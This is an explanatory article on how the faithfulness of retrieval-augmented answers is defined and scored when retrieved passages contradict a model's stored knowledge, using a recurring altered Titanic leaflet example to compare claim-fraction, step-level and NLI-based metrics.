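# Measuring the faithfulness of retrieval-grounded answers when the retrieved text contradicts what the model knows

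## Retrieved text, stored knowledge and what faithfulness means

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives documents fetched for a question before answering it. A hospital might use RAG to give a model treatment guidelines that are newer than its training data. The answer can draw on both the documents and what the model learned in training. An answer is faithful when the documents support it. Faithfulness is hardest to measure when the documents are false or contradict what the model learned, but these cases also reveal the most because the two sources lead to different answers.

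### How a RAG system produces an answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the method under that name. Their system has a retriever, which finds text, and a generator, which writes the answer. They divided a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One neural network converted every passage into a vector (a list of numbers), and another converted the question into a vector of the same length. Earlier training had adjusted both networks so that a question and the passages that answer it receive similar vectors. The retriever scores a passage $z$ for a question $x$ by multiplying the two vectors together:

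$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\mathbf{d}(z)^{\top}\mathbf{q}(x)\big)$$

The system keeps the best-scoring passages, five or ten of them in training, and joins each one to the question. The generator, a language model called BART with 400 million parameters, then assigns a probability to each possible answer $y$ given that passage. Different passages may favour different answers, so the system adds the probabilities up and weights each by the passage's retrieval score:

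$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Many later systems drop the sum and put all the passages in the prompt of a general-purpose chat model, which writes one answer from them. Here, "context" means the retrieved text in the prompt, and a "passage" is one piece of it.

Neither arrangement confines the answer to the passages. The generator is a language model, and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, already hold a great deal of information. The knowledge a model gained in training and can state without any document is called its parametric knowledge, or "memory" for short. Lewis and colleagues found clear evidence of it in their own system. On Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that can only copy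 answers from passages would have scored zero on those questions. In another test, the system wrote quiz clues about Ernest Hemingway. The passages guided it to the first word of each book title, but after that word no single passage influenced it much more than the others. Without any passages, BART could complete "The Sun" as *The Sun Also Rises*.

The same experiments showed how much documents can affect an answer. The researchers listed 82 political offices, such as the presidency of Peru, whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one. With the 2016 Wikipedia, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 Wikipedia, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong year's Wikipedia, accuracy fell to 12% or lower. Changing the documents would have had little effect if the system had relied mainly on memory.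 The remaining errors, around 30%, are unexplained. The retriever may have missed the right passage, or the generator may have ignored it.

Parametric knowledge need not be true. If a model names Paris as the capital of Italy, *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) counts that stored association as parametric knowledge. Researchers usually find out what a model has stored by asking for a closed-book answer, which the model gives without seeing any document. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) also asked for background. When asked for the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, a model had to give a name and explain how that person came to lead the company. The researchers discarded replies of "Unknown", which suggest that the model recalls nothing usable, but kept wrong answers because they also come from the model's parameters.

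### Three kinds of conflict

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) sorted contradictions into three kinds in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses the same division.

In a context-memory conflict, the context and the model's parametric knowledge give different answers. Xu and colleagues name two main causes. The first is that a model's parameters stay fixed after training while the world changes, so an up-to-date article about a new president will contradict an older model. The second is misinformation, which someone may plant on the web or in a conversation. The context is usually right when the model is out of date, but the model's parametric knowledge may be right when the context contains misinformation. The prompt alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, because both involve a passage that contradicts the answer the model would otherwise have given.

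In an inter-context conflict, the passages contradict each other. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) includes a test of this kind, in which one item has documents that disagree about the name of the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi*. In an intra-memory conflict, which requires no documents, the model gives different answers when the same question is reworded. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes this mainly to conflicting information in the training data.

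Context-memory conflict is by far the most studied type, but intra-memory conflict can interfere with testing for it. If a model's closed-book answer changes with the wording of the question, the model has no settled answer for a passage to contradict. The conflict also depends on the model. A passage that contradicts what one model knows may agree with what another knows, or may concern something a third never learned. Xu and colleagues therefore advise testers to select, for each model, the questions on which its stored knowledge contradicts the passage.

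### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is the property of an answer whose content the context supports, whether or not the context is true. Factuality is the property of an answer that is true of the real world, whatever the context contains. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, wrote the two standards out as formulas. Each breaks an answer $a$ into claims $c$ and compares them with a reference text $R$. The notation $R \models c$ means that $R$ gives sufficient evidence for $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ means that $R$ contradicts it. A value of 1 marks a failure:

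$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \text{ if some } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \text{ if some } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific and untrue}$$

In that study, $R$ was a short list of correct answers from a question set. The faithfulness formula applies unchanged to retrieved passages, but the factuality formula does not, because it counts any contradiction of $R$ as an error. If $R$ were a false passage, a correct answer would fail for contradicting it. A tester therefore has to check factuality against the world alone when the retrieved text conflicts with what the model knows.

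A claim can be unfaithful without contradicting anything. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) separates intrinsic failures, which misrepresent material in the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material that the document lacks. One summary in the paper dated a London mayoral election to 2016, which was correct but did not appear in the source article.

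A small example makes the definitions concrete. The *Titanic* sank in 1912 after hitting an iceberg. A tester takes a leaflet about the ship, changes the year to 1915, leaves the iceberg in place, and gives the leaflet to a model together with the question "When did the *Titanic* sink?" The altered leaflet is a counterfactual context, meaning a passage that someone has changed or written so that it supports an answer that is false in the real world. Suppose that four models respond as follows:

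- Response A: 1915, after hitting an iceberg.
- Response B: 1912, after hitting an iceberg.
- Response C: The leaflet gives 1915, and other sources give 1912.
- Response D: The leaflet does not give the year.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "1912, after hitting an iceberg", in reply to the leaflet before the change | Response A |
| **Unfaithful** | Response B | Response D |

Response A is false but faithful to the leaflet. The leaflet supports Response B's claim about the iceberg but not its year, so a yes-or-no verdict would mark the whole response unfaithful even though it is true. A claim-by-claim score would give it partial credit.

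Response C is harder to place, so the table omits it. Both halves of the response are true, but the leaflet supports only the first. The leaflet does not mention other sources, so C is unfaithful on the strict definition even though it reports the leaflet accurately. Response D is worded as an abstention, which means declining to answer because the context does not settle the question. The leaflet does give a year, so D is both unfaithful and false. A grader that checked only for a wrong date would miss this error.

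Answers that are true but unfaithful are common outside artificial tests. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) describes a news article that mentions only "Mr Juncker". The model's summary called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, which was correct but not stated in the article. The researchers labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries by BART. Of these, 441 were unsupported but true, and 421 were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. Maynez and colleagues, by contrast, had found more than 90% of extrinsic additions to be wrong. The two studies used different models, and one judged individual items while the other judged whole stretches of text, so neither figure is a general rate. Both show that an unsupported claim is not necessarily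 false.

Faithfulness is more practical to measure than factual truth. Karpowicz (2025) points out in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* that checking whether an answer is supported requires only the answer and the evidence, while factual truth lies outside the model. However, a supported answer can still be false. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the word differently in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, where a citation is faithful only if the model actually relied on the cited document to produce the answer.

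### Why testers make the passage disagree with the model

Testing under conflict also helps show where an answer came from. When the passage agrees with what the model knows, a correct answer could come from either, as *DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) points out. One of its questions asks which country borders both Belarus and Romania. The passage describes Ukraine and its neighbours, and the model answers "Ukraine", which it might have said without the passage. The researchers then replace "Ukraine" with "Brazil" in the passage and ask the same question. An answer of "Brazil" must now come from the passage, while "Ukraine" suggests the model answered from memory.

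The ambiguity affects a large share of ordinary test questions. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested two models on 100 factual questions without any documents. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 74 correctly, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 answered 49. When a model can already answer a question this way, a correct answer given with a good passage is no evidence that the model used the passage. Stronger models store more knowledge, so the problem grows as models improve.

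Neeman and colleagues also measured a drop in accuracy that an ordinary test, which uses only the original passages, would miss. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model in the usual way, on questions with accurate passages. It scored 79.3% on 1,365 test questions with their original passages, but 66.8% on the same questions with altered passages, where the correct response was the altered answer. The researchers always supplied the relevant passage themselves, so the retriever cannot explain the 12.5-point gap.

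*FIDES* (2026) adds a second argument. Standard question-answering tests do not separate a retriever that finds poor evidence from a model that does not follow good evidence. If the tester keeps the passage fixed except for one controlled edit, the retriever cannot affect the result, so *FIDES* attributes any fall in accuracy to a failure to follow the evidence. That is slightly too strong, because a passage in which Brazil borders Poland is odd as well as false, and some of the fall may come from the oddness. Still, the edit makes the passage's answer differ from the model's stored answer, which no accurate passage can do when the stored answer is right.

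### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Much of the literature reports these results as rates of "hallucination", a word with two meanings that can classify the same answer differently in this kind of test. Maynez and colleagues use it for any part of a summary that the input document does not support. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", without reference to any input document, and treats a model's error rate on a set of factual questions as its hallucination rate.

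Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace how the meaning of "hallucination" changed. Early work on machine translation used the word for output unrelated to the source sentence, and research on summarization also defined it relative to a source. As models began to answer questions without a source, researchers extended the word to factual errors in general. The paper gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher who works on factual questions might not, because it is true.

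When a question has one right answer and the passage offers an answer to it, the two meanings disagree only if the passage is false or the reply adds true details missing from the passage, like Juncker's first name. If the passage is true, a reply that matches it is both supported and true, and a reply that contradicts it is both unsupported and false. If the passage is false, a reply that matches it is supported but false, and the true reply is unsupported. The choice of meaning can greatly change a published hallucination rate. A model that gave response A to the *Titanic* question nine times in ten, and response B the tenth time, would have a hallucination rate of 10% under the first meaning and 90% under the second.

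Some researchers have tried to clarify the terms. Ming and colleagues use "factual hallucination" for output that departs from real-world facts and "faithfulness hallucination" for output that departs from the context. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination from factuality and defines hallucination as output inconsistent with the input or the training data. If a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to that document, a model that replies "Paris" has hallucinated, although Paris is correct. A model whose training ended in 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest host has made a factual error without hallucinating, because its answer agrees with its training data. The distinction is clear, but readers still have to find out which definition an unexplained "hallucination rate" uses.

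### When faithfulness is a requirement

An unfaithful answer is not necessarily a bad one. If someone wants to know when the *Titanic* sank, response B is what they need and response A misleads them. Response B is a failure only when an instruction or the task itself requires the model to answer from the documents.

Liu and colleagues build this condition into their definition. A tester must specify what counts as the truth for the task, which part of it the model can see, and a "conflict policy" for deciding which source takes priority when two disagree. In their RAG example, retrieved documents override memory, while answers to factual questions without documents are judged against the real world. They accept that the choice of policy can be subjective and ask only that testers state it. Ming and colleagues state theirs in the prompt, which instructs the model to answer "using only the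 information provided in the context". Sometimes the task implies the policy, as when a user asks for a summary of a contract or asks what a document contains. Bang and colleagues likewise hold that, when the input contradicts a well-known fact, whether following the instruction matters more than being right depends on the application.

Suppose the prompt in the *Titanic* example includes an instruction to answer only from the leaflet. Response A now complies and response B does not. Response C reports the leaflet correctly but goes beyond it, and response D gets the leaflet wrong. A faithfulness score does not settle the separate question of whether it is good conduct for a model to repeat a false date without comment, even under such an instruction.

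## Adherence scores: how much of an answer the passage supports

An adherence score measures how faithful an answer is to its context. The standard procedure is to split the answer into claims, check each one against the context, and divide the number of supported claims by the total. The score depends on what the tester counts as a claim and what they count as support.

### Splitting, checking and dividing

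Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, automated the procedure with a language model. Their tool, RAGAS, first gives the model the question and the answer and asks it to write one or more statements for each sentence of the answer. The question helps because a bare reply of "1912" is not a statement until the model combines it with the question. A second prompt lists the statements beside the context and asks for a short explanation and a yes-or-no verdict on each. If $S$ is the set of statements and $V$ is the set of those that the model judges supported, the faithfulness score is

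$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

Ragas' *Faithfulness*, a page of the tool's current documentation, gives an example in which the context describes Albert Einstein as a German-born physicist, born on 14 March 1879, and the answer says he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The answer makes two statements, and the context supports the place but not the date, so the score is 0.5. The context doesn't literally say he was born in Germany, but a statement counts as supported if a reader can infer it from the context. Testers can also check the statements with a small classifier instead of a language model. Some evaluators use natural language inference (NLI) models, which decide whether one text entails another, for the same job.

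Es and colleagues tested the score on 50 Wikipedia pages about events from 2022 onwards. ChatGPT answered a question about each page twice, once with the page's introduction and once without it, and human annotators chose the more faithful answer. RAGAS gave the annotators' choice the higher score in 95% of the pairs. When ChatGPT instead marked each answer from 0 to 10, agreement was 72%, so splitting the answer into claims seems to have helped. But the pairs were an easy test, because the events were more recent than the model's training data and an answer written without the page had little chance of matching it. Picking the better of two answers is also easier than measuring how much of one answer the context supports.

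### Scoring the *Titanic* responses

In the *Titanic* example, the altered leaflet supports both claims in response A ("1915, after hitting an iceberg"), so A scores 1. It supports one of the two claims in response B ("1912, after hitting an iceberg") and one of the two in response C ("The leaflet gives 1915, and other sources give 1912"), so each scores 1/2. Response D ("The leaflet does not give the year") makes a single unsupported claim and scores 0.

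B and C get the same score, although B contradicts the leaflet's date without mentioning it, while C reports the date accurately and warns that other sources disagree. The formula counts an unsupported claim the same way whether the passage contradicts it or omits it, and telling the reader where a claim comes from doesn't raise the score. Deleting the warning from C would raise its score to 1, the same as response A, which gives a false date with no hint of doubt.

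The arithmetic is correct, since the formula counts only support. But a developer who chose between models on this score alone would favour those that repeat false passages and leave out caveats. Some researchers deliberately build systems that answer more like C does. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) describes one that reports both the information in the context and the model's own knowledge, then commits to an answer or abstains. Pham Van and Tran score it against the real-world answer. An adherence score would count the model's own knowledge as unsupported whenever it was missing from the context.

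A tester can distinguish B from C by counting contradicted claims separately from claims the passage does not mention. B then has one contradicted claim and C has none, because nothing in the leaflet contradicts the claim that other sources give another date. Maynez and colleagues drew a similar distinction between misrepresenting a document and adding to it.

Padding can also raise the score. If response B added that the *Titanic* was a ship and that it sank, the leaflet would support both additions and the score would rise to 3/4, even though the date, which is all the user asked for, would still contradict the leaflet. The splitting step can also change the score. A model might extract a third claim from response C, that the sources disagree, and the score would fall to 1/3 without any change to the response.

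### The four TRACe measures

Other measures can recover some of what the fraction misses. Friel, Belyi and Sanyal (2024), in *RAGBench*, placed adherence in a set of four, which they named TRACe: utilization, relevance, adherence and completeness. RAGBench itself is a collection of 100,000 examples from 12 question-answering datasets, in fields such as medicine, law, finance and customer support. For each retrieved document $d_i$, a labeller marks the part $R_i$ that is useful for answering the question and the part $U_i$ that the response uses. With lengths counted in sentences, the measures for one example are:

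$$\text{relevance} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Len}(R_i)}{\sum_i \text{Len}(d_i)} \qquad \text{utilization} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Len}(U_i)}{\sum_i \text{Len}(d_i)}$$

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Len}(R_i \cap U_i)}{\sum_i \text{Len}(R_i)}$$

$$\text{adherence} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the context supports every part of the response} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Relevance describes the retriever, and the other three describe the model that writes the answer. When relevance and utilization are both low, the retriever is probably fetching too much text. When only utilization is low, the model is using the retrieved text poorly. A response can use much of the context and still be incomplete if it uses the wrong parts.

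Suppose that the *Titanic* leaflet has ten sentences, of which one gives the year and another mentions the iceberg. Only the sentence with the year is needed to answer the question, so relevance is 1/10 for every response. The other scores differ:

| Response | Share of claims supported | Utilization | Completeness | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1915, iceberg | 1 | 2/10 | 1 | Yes |
| B: 1912, iceberg | 1/2 | 1/10 | 0 | No |
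| C: leaflet 1915, others 1912 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1 | No |
| D: no year given | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Completeness separates B from C because C includes the information in the relevant sentence and B does not. A completeness score does not prove that the model relied on the passage, because the labeller sees only the documents, the question and the response, and has to infer whether the model used the passage from the match between them.

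Friel and colleagues scored adherence as yes or no for the whole response to match existing work on hallucination detection. One unsupported sentence is enough for a "no". This suits a setting such as medical advice, where a single invented dose can do harm. But a response with one unsupported sentence in twenty gets the same label as a complete fabrication, and long responses have more chances to fail. RAGBench also labels individual sentences, so a tester can compute the fraction that the passage supports.

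GPT-4 produced the labels. It identified which sentences in each response the context supported, and a response passed if every sentence was supported. To check the labels, Friel and colleagues used DelucionQA, a set of questions about the 2023 Jeep Gladiator manual, with answers in which people had already marked the hallucinations. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on 93% of whole responses and 95% of the marked spans within them. Agreement on relevance was lower, at 78% on 40 examples that the researchers annotated themselves.

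The 93% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. In each of RAGBench's datasets, between 1% and 20% of the responses contain unsupported content. If DelucionQA is in that range, a labeller that approved everything would agree with people at least 80% of the time. A car manual is also an easy test, because GPT-4 is unlikely to know anything that strongly contradicts it. High agreement there doesn't show that the labels would be as good for a leaflet with the wrong year.

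RAGAS did much worse on RAGBench than on the Wikipedia pairs. Friel and colleagues measured how often each tool would rank a supported response above one with unsupported content, where 0.5 is chance. RAGAS, running on GPT-3.5, scored between 0.52 and 0.70 across the 12 datasets. A small NLI model they trained on RAGBench scored between 0.64 and 0.87, though part of its advantage may come from learning how GPT-4 labels responses. GPT-3.5 is now very old, so these figures are weak evidence of how RAGAS would perform with a current model. They do show that a tool can reach 95% agreement on one test and score near chance on another.

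### Words, sentences, claims and reasoning steps

The least computationally demanding way to score support is to count words. Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, proposed K-Precision, the share of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words) that also appear in the passage. An older measure, K-F1, also factors in how much of the passage the response covers, which lowers the score of a short answer based on a long passage. Across 544 responses, K-Precision had a correlation of 0.50 with human judgements, compared with 0.55 for a GPT-4 judge and 0.24 for a GPT-3.5 judge. K-F1 had a slightly negative correlation.

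However, word counting is badly suited to altered passages. If the leaflet contains all five words of "1915, after hitting an iceberg", response A gets a K-Precision of 1. Response B differs by one word and gets 0.8, even though that word is the answer to the question. The same problem occurs with ordinary passages. Adlakha and colleagues found that partly supported responses tended to copy the passage's wording but change some details. For example, one passage gave a dragonfly's cruising speed as about 9.9 miles per hour, and GPT-3.5 answered 10–15.

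Some systems instead compare meanings by converting clauses into vectors and measuring their similarity. Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026), in *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, used this method on answers to 90 programming questions, with textbooks as the source. They counted a clause as supported if its similarity to some textbook clause was above 0.7. For six older models with ordinary retrieval, median adherence was between 22% and 40%. These figures depend heavily on the threshold. They report that a much lower one gave a score of 100% even to details outside the textbook, while 0.9 or higher rejected many clauses that should have passed. The method also has no obvious way to credit a conclusion that follows from two clauses together, and it could easily accept a wrong year, since "sank in 1912" and "sank in 1915"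 are nearly the same clause.

Checking whole sentences avoids matching individual words, but many sentences contain several facts. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted an average of 4.4 facts per sentence in biographies by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A checker must either fail such a sentence outright or call it "partly supported", a label that different people apply differently. Min and colleagues instead split text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. For a response $y$ with atomic facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

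$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a supported fact and 0 for any other. This is the same fraction as in RAGAS with a different source. Min and colleagues used Wikipedia as $C$, and ChatGPT's biographies scored 58%. Despite its name, FActScore measures truth only as far as the source is reliable. With the altered leaflet as $C$, it would measure faithfulness instead.

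The definition assumes that support is never debatable, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists the same assumptions. The third assumption fails when a retriever returns one passage that dates the sinking to 1912 and another that dates it to 1915, because the context then both supports and contradicts each date. Min and colleagues found an inconsistency even within a single Wikipedia entry, where a table credited a film with one award for its director and the text credited it with several.

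An LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answer) can rate the whole response at once. In *RAGXplain*, Cohen, Houri and colleagues (2026) compared such a judge's adherence ratings with those of trained annotators on 100 answers. The rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. A single rating is easy to compare between systems but doesn't locate the error, so the judge's written explanation is the only guide to what went wrong.

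None of these units covers the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. *GRACE: Step-Level Benchmark for Faithful Reasoning over Context* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) checks that reasoning one step at a time. A step passes if each new claim in it is directly supported by the context or follows logically from it. For the test set, human annotators labelled 2,044 steps from 437 reasoning traces. (A different benchmark named GRACE, by Pham Van and Tran, keeps a question fixed and alters the facts supplied with it.)

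Among the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct final answer, so scoring only the final answer would have missed those errors. This figure isn't a general rate, because the researchers chose traces on which LLM judges had disagreed. That selection also makes the steps hard to grade. The best model they tested, Gemini-3.1-Pro, scored 81 out of 100 on F1, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.

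The step-level benchmark also sorts errors by type, and its categories fit the *Titanic* responses well. Response B's date would be a "contradiction". Response D would be "evidence neglect", which means claiming that information is missing when it is present. The second half of response C would be a "groundedness violation", which covers claims that no reference supports, including those from outside knowledge. C still fails the check, but the categories distinguish its error from B's.

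Step-level scores can also show when training makes a model's steps less faithful. When Pham and colleagues rewarded a 1.7-billion-parameter model only for its final answers, its answers improved, but the average faithfulness of its steps, as graded by another model, fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps raised the average to 74.6 and improved the answers further. Rewarding only final answers caused a smaller drop in faithfulness in an 8-billion-parameter model and no drop in a 4-billion-parameter model.

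### Answers that admit a gap

Support-based scores work especially poorly when a response says the context lacks the answer. The context rarely lists what it omits, so a strict checker finds nothing to support "I don't have that information", even when the statement is correct.

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, encountered this problem in a pilot study from November 2026. The study used five questions with three parts each. In one, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for admission, what English test score is necessary and whether a 70% average is enough. Mohammadi paired each question with six selections of reference material, five of which left at least one part uncovered, making 30 cases. A good response answers the covered parts and withholds an answer to the rest. A purpose-built LLM judge graded each part separately. Its verdicts included one for correct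 withholding and another for a correct answer with an added unsupported claim.

Mohammadi also labelled 20 responses by hand for whether they contained any unsupported claim. The purpose-built judge agreed with 19 of these labels, and RAGAS, running on the same model, agreed with 15. RAGAS scored every response below 1, including the five that Mohammadi had found clean. A tool that failed every response would also have agreed with 15. Moving the pass mark did not help, because no threshold separated the clean responses from the others. RAGAS had counted "I don't have that information", advice, and arithmetic on figures from the material as unsupported. Mohammadi concludes that a metric like RAGAS, which measures whether a response stays within its context, is unsuitable when the context is incomplete by design, but does not consider this a flaw in RAGAS.

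The comparison is very small, and one person wrote the cases, the judge's rubric and the hand labels, which favours the purpose-built judge. That judge also looked weaker on finer distinctions, agreeing with Mohammadi on the exact verdict for only 20 of 30 parts in the last round of hand checks. Many of the disagreements involved answers that slightly overstated the source, such as a flat "No" where the source said that many job sites prohibit bots. The explanation for RAGAS's errors is more convincing than the 15-to-19 comparison because it follows from how the score works.

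The choice of instruction and judge also affected the pilot's results. With no instruction about sources, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to answer only from the material reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. For the covered parts, the original judge found an added claim in 25% of Claude Haiku 4.5's uninstructed answers, while a stronger judge found one in 56% of the same answers.

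Some scoring methods keep admissions of ignorance out of the fraction. Min and colleagues drop responses that decline to answer, but a model can then raise its score by attempting only easy questions. *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, first uses a separate judge to detect such responses. A response that declines to answer scores 1 if the context lacks the answer and 0 if the context contains it. Answering when the context lacks the answer also scores 0, and all other responses get the ordinary score. Response D would therefore score 0, but the same words would score 1 if the leaflet gave no year. The rule would not change the scores of responses in Mohammadi's pilot that answer one part of a question and withhold another, because *MTRAG* treats those as partial answers and gives them the ordinary faithfulness score.

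## Natural language inference as the test of support

Counting supported claims requires a way to decide whether a passage supports a claim. Many checkers treat this as natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). The passage is the premise and each claim in the answer is a hypothesis, and a claim counts as supported only if the passage entails it.

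### Why the premise can be false

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) defines entailment using possible worlds, the different ways things could have been. A set of sentences $T$ entails a hypothesis $h$ if $h$ is true in every possible world where all the sentences in $T$ are true. $T$ contradicts $h$ if $h$ is false in all of those worlds, and $h$ is neutral if it is true in some of them and false in others.

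The altered leaflet dates the sinking of the *Titanic* to 1915. In every world where the leaflet is true, the ship sank in 1915, so the leaflet entails that date and contradicts 1912. It is neutral on whether the ship had four funnels, which it does not mention. The leaflet is false in the real world, so that world is not checked and real history does not affect the label. NLI therefore looks like the right test for faithfulness, which also ignores whether the context is true.

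In practice, many definitions are looser. *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) describes an older one, under which a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader with ordinary background knowledge would infer from the text that the hypothesis is probably true. Even simple inferences need some background knowledge, such as that a person standing outside a building is not also inside it. But for many people, the year the *Titanic* sank is also background knowledge. A reader who knows it would not conclude from one leaflet that the ship probably sank in 1915, so an answer faithful to the leaflet could fail the test under this definition. There is little guidance on how much background knowledge to allow.

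*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mostly avoids the problem by counting a claim as faithful if a generic reader would agree that it is true "according to the given doc". A reader can agree that the claim about 1915 is true according to the document without believing it.

### Scoring a long context

Most NLI datasets pair single sentences, while a retrieved context may run to pages. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) shows how badly this mismatch can affect a checker. In one example, a three-sentence summary of a four-sentence document ends with an unsupported sentence. An NLI model that compared the two whole texts gave a 0.91 probability that the document entailed the summary. When the model compared the texts sentence by sentence, no document sentence scored above 0.04 for the unsupported one.

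Their method therefore cuts the document into $M$ chunks, usually sentences, and the summary into $N$ sentences. The NLI model scores every pair, which gives an entailment probability $E_{ij}$ for document chunk $i$ and summary sentence $j$. For each summary sentence, the method keeps the highest score that any chunk gave it, and then averages these:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{i} E_{ij}$$

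In the example, the three highest scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scores 0.67. Without its last sentence, it would score 0.985.

The same procedure works for the *Titanic* responses once a tester has split them into claims. Suppose that the altered leaflet has three sentences and that an NLI model gives these invented entailment probabilities:

| Leaflet sentence | "It sank in 1915" | "It sank in 1912" | "It hit an iceberg" |
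|---|---|---|---|
| The *Titanic* sank in 1915. | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| It went down after hitting an iceberg. | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| It was built in Belfast. | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Highest** | **0.97** | **0.05** | **0.95** |

Response A (1915, iceberg) scores (0.97 + 0.95)/2 = 0.96. Response B (1912, iceberg) scores (0.05 + 0.95)/2 = 0.50. With any pass mark between 0.50 and 0.96, only Response A, the faithful answer, passes.

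Laban and colleagues tested the method on six collections of summaries that people had marked as consistent or inconsistent with the source. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries so that guessing scores 50%. The maximum-then-average rule reached 72.1%. Replacing the maximum with a small trained layer that uses the full distribution of scores for each sentence gave 74.4%. The best earlier method scored 69.4%.

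However, the benefit of splitting depends on the NLI model. With a model trained on one general NLI dataset, the simple rule scored 56.4% on whole texts and 70.3% on sentence pairs. With VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset built around contrasting pieces of evidence, added to the training data, the rule scored 72.1% either way. Splitting can also miss support that is spread across sentences. If one sentence says that the *Titanic* sank on its first voyage and another dates that voyage to 1915, neither alone entails the year of the sinking, and the maximum rule would miss it. Two-sentence chunks can catch some of these cases, but they raised the best score only from 74.4% to 74.7%.

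### When the passages disagree

Suppose the retriever returns a second leaflet, which correctly says "The *Titanic* sank in 1912." If this sentence entails the 1912 claim with a probability of, say, 0.97, the highest score for that claim rises from 0.05 to 0.97, and no other claim's score changes. Responses A and B now both score 0.96. An answer that asserted both dates and left out the iceberg would score 0.97, higher than either, although it contradicts itself.

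Under the maximum rule, a claim passes if any chunk supports it, so every date that appears in some passage passes. The rule would still reject 1920, which is in neither leaflet, but it can't distinguish the two responses on the only point where they differ.

Joining the leaflets into one premise makes the problem worse in theory, because they cannot both be true and a contradictory premise trivially entails every hypothesis, including 1920. A real NLI model would still produce a probability, but the definition of entailment gives no sensible value to compare it with.

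Keeping the contradiction score helps with part of this. An NLI model gives a probability for each of its three labels, and a tester can take the highest contradiction score for each claim as well as the highest entailment score. With more invented numbers:

| Claim | Entailment, altered leaflet | Contradiction, altered leaflet | Entailment, both leaflets | Contradiction, both leaflets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
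| It sank in 1915 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| It sank in 1912 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| It hit an iceberg | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| It had four funnels | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With the altered leaflet alone, the 1912 date and the four funnels both score low on entailment. The date also scores high on contradiction because the leaflet gives a different one, while the funnels score low because the leaflet doesn't mention them. With both leaflets, each date scores high on entailment and on contradiction. A tester can infer from this that the passages disagree about the date, but not which date is right or whether the answer should have mentioned the disagreement.

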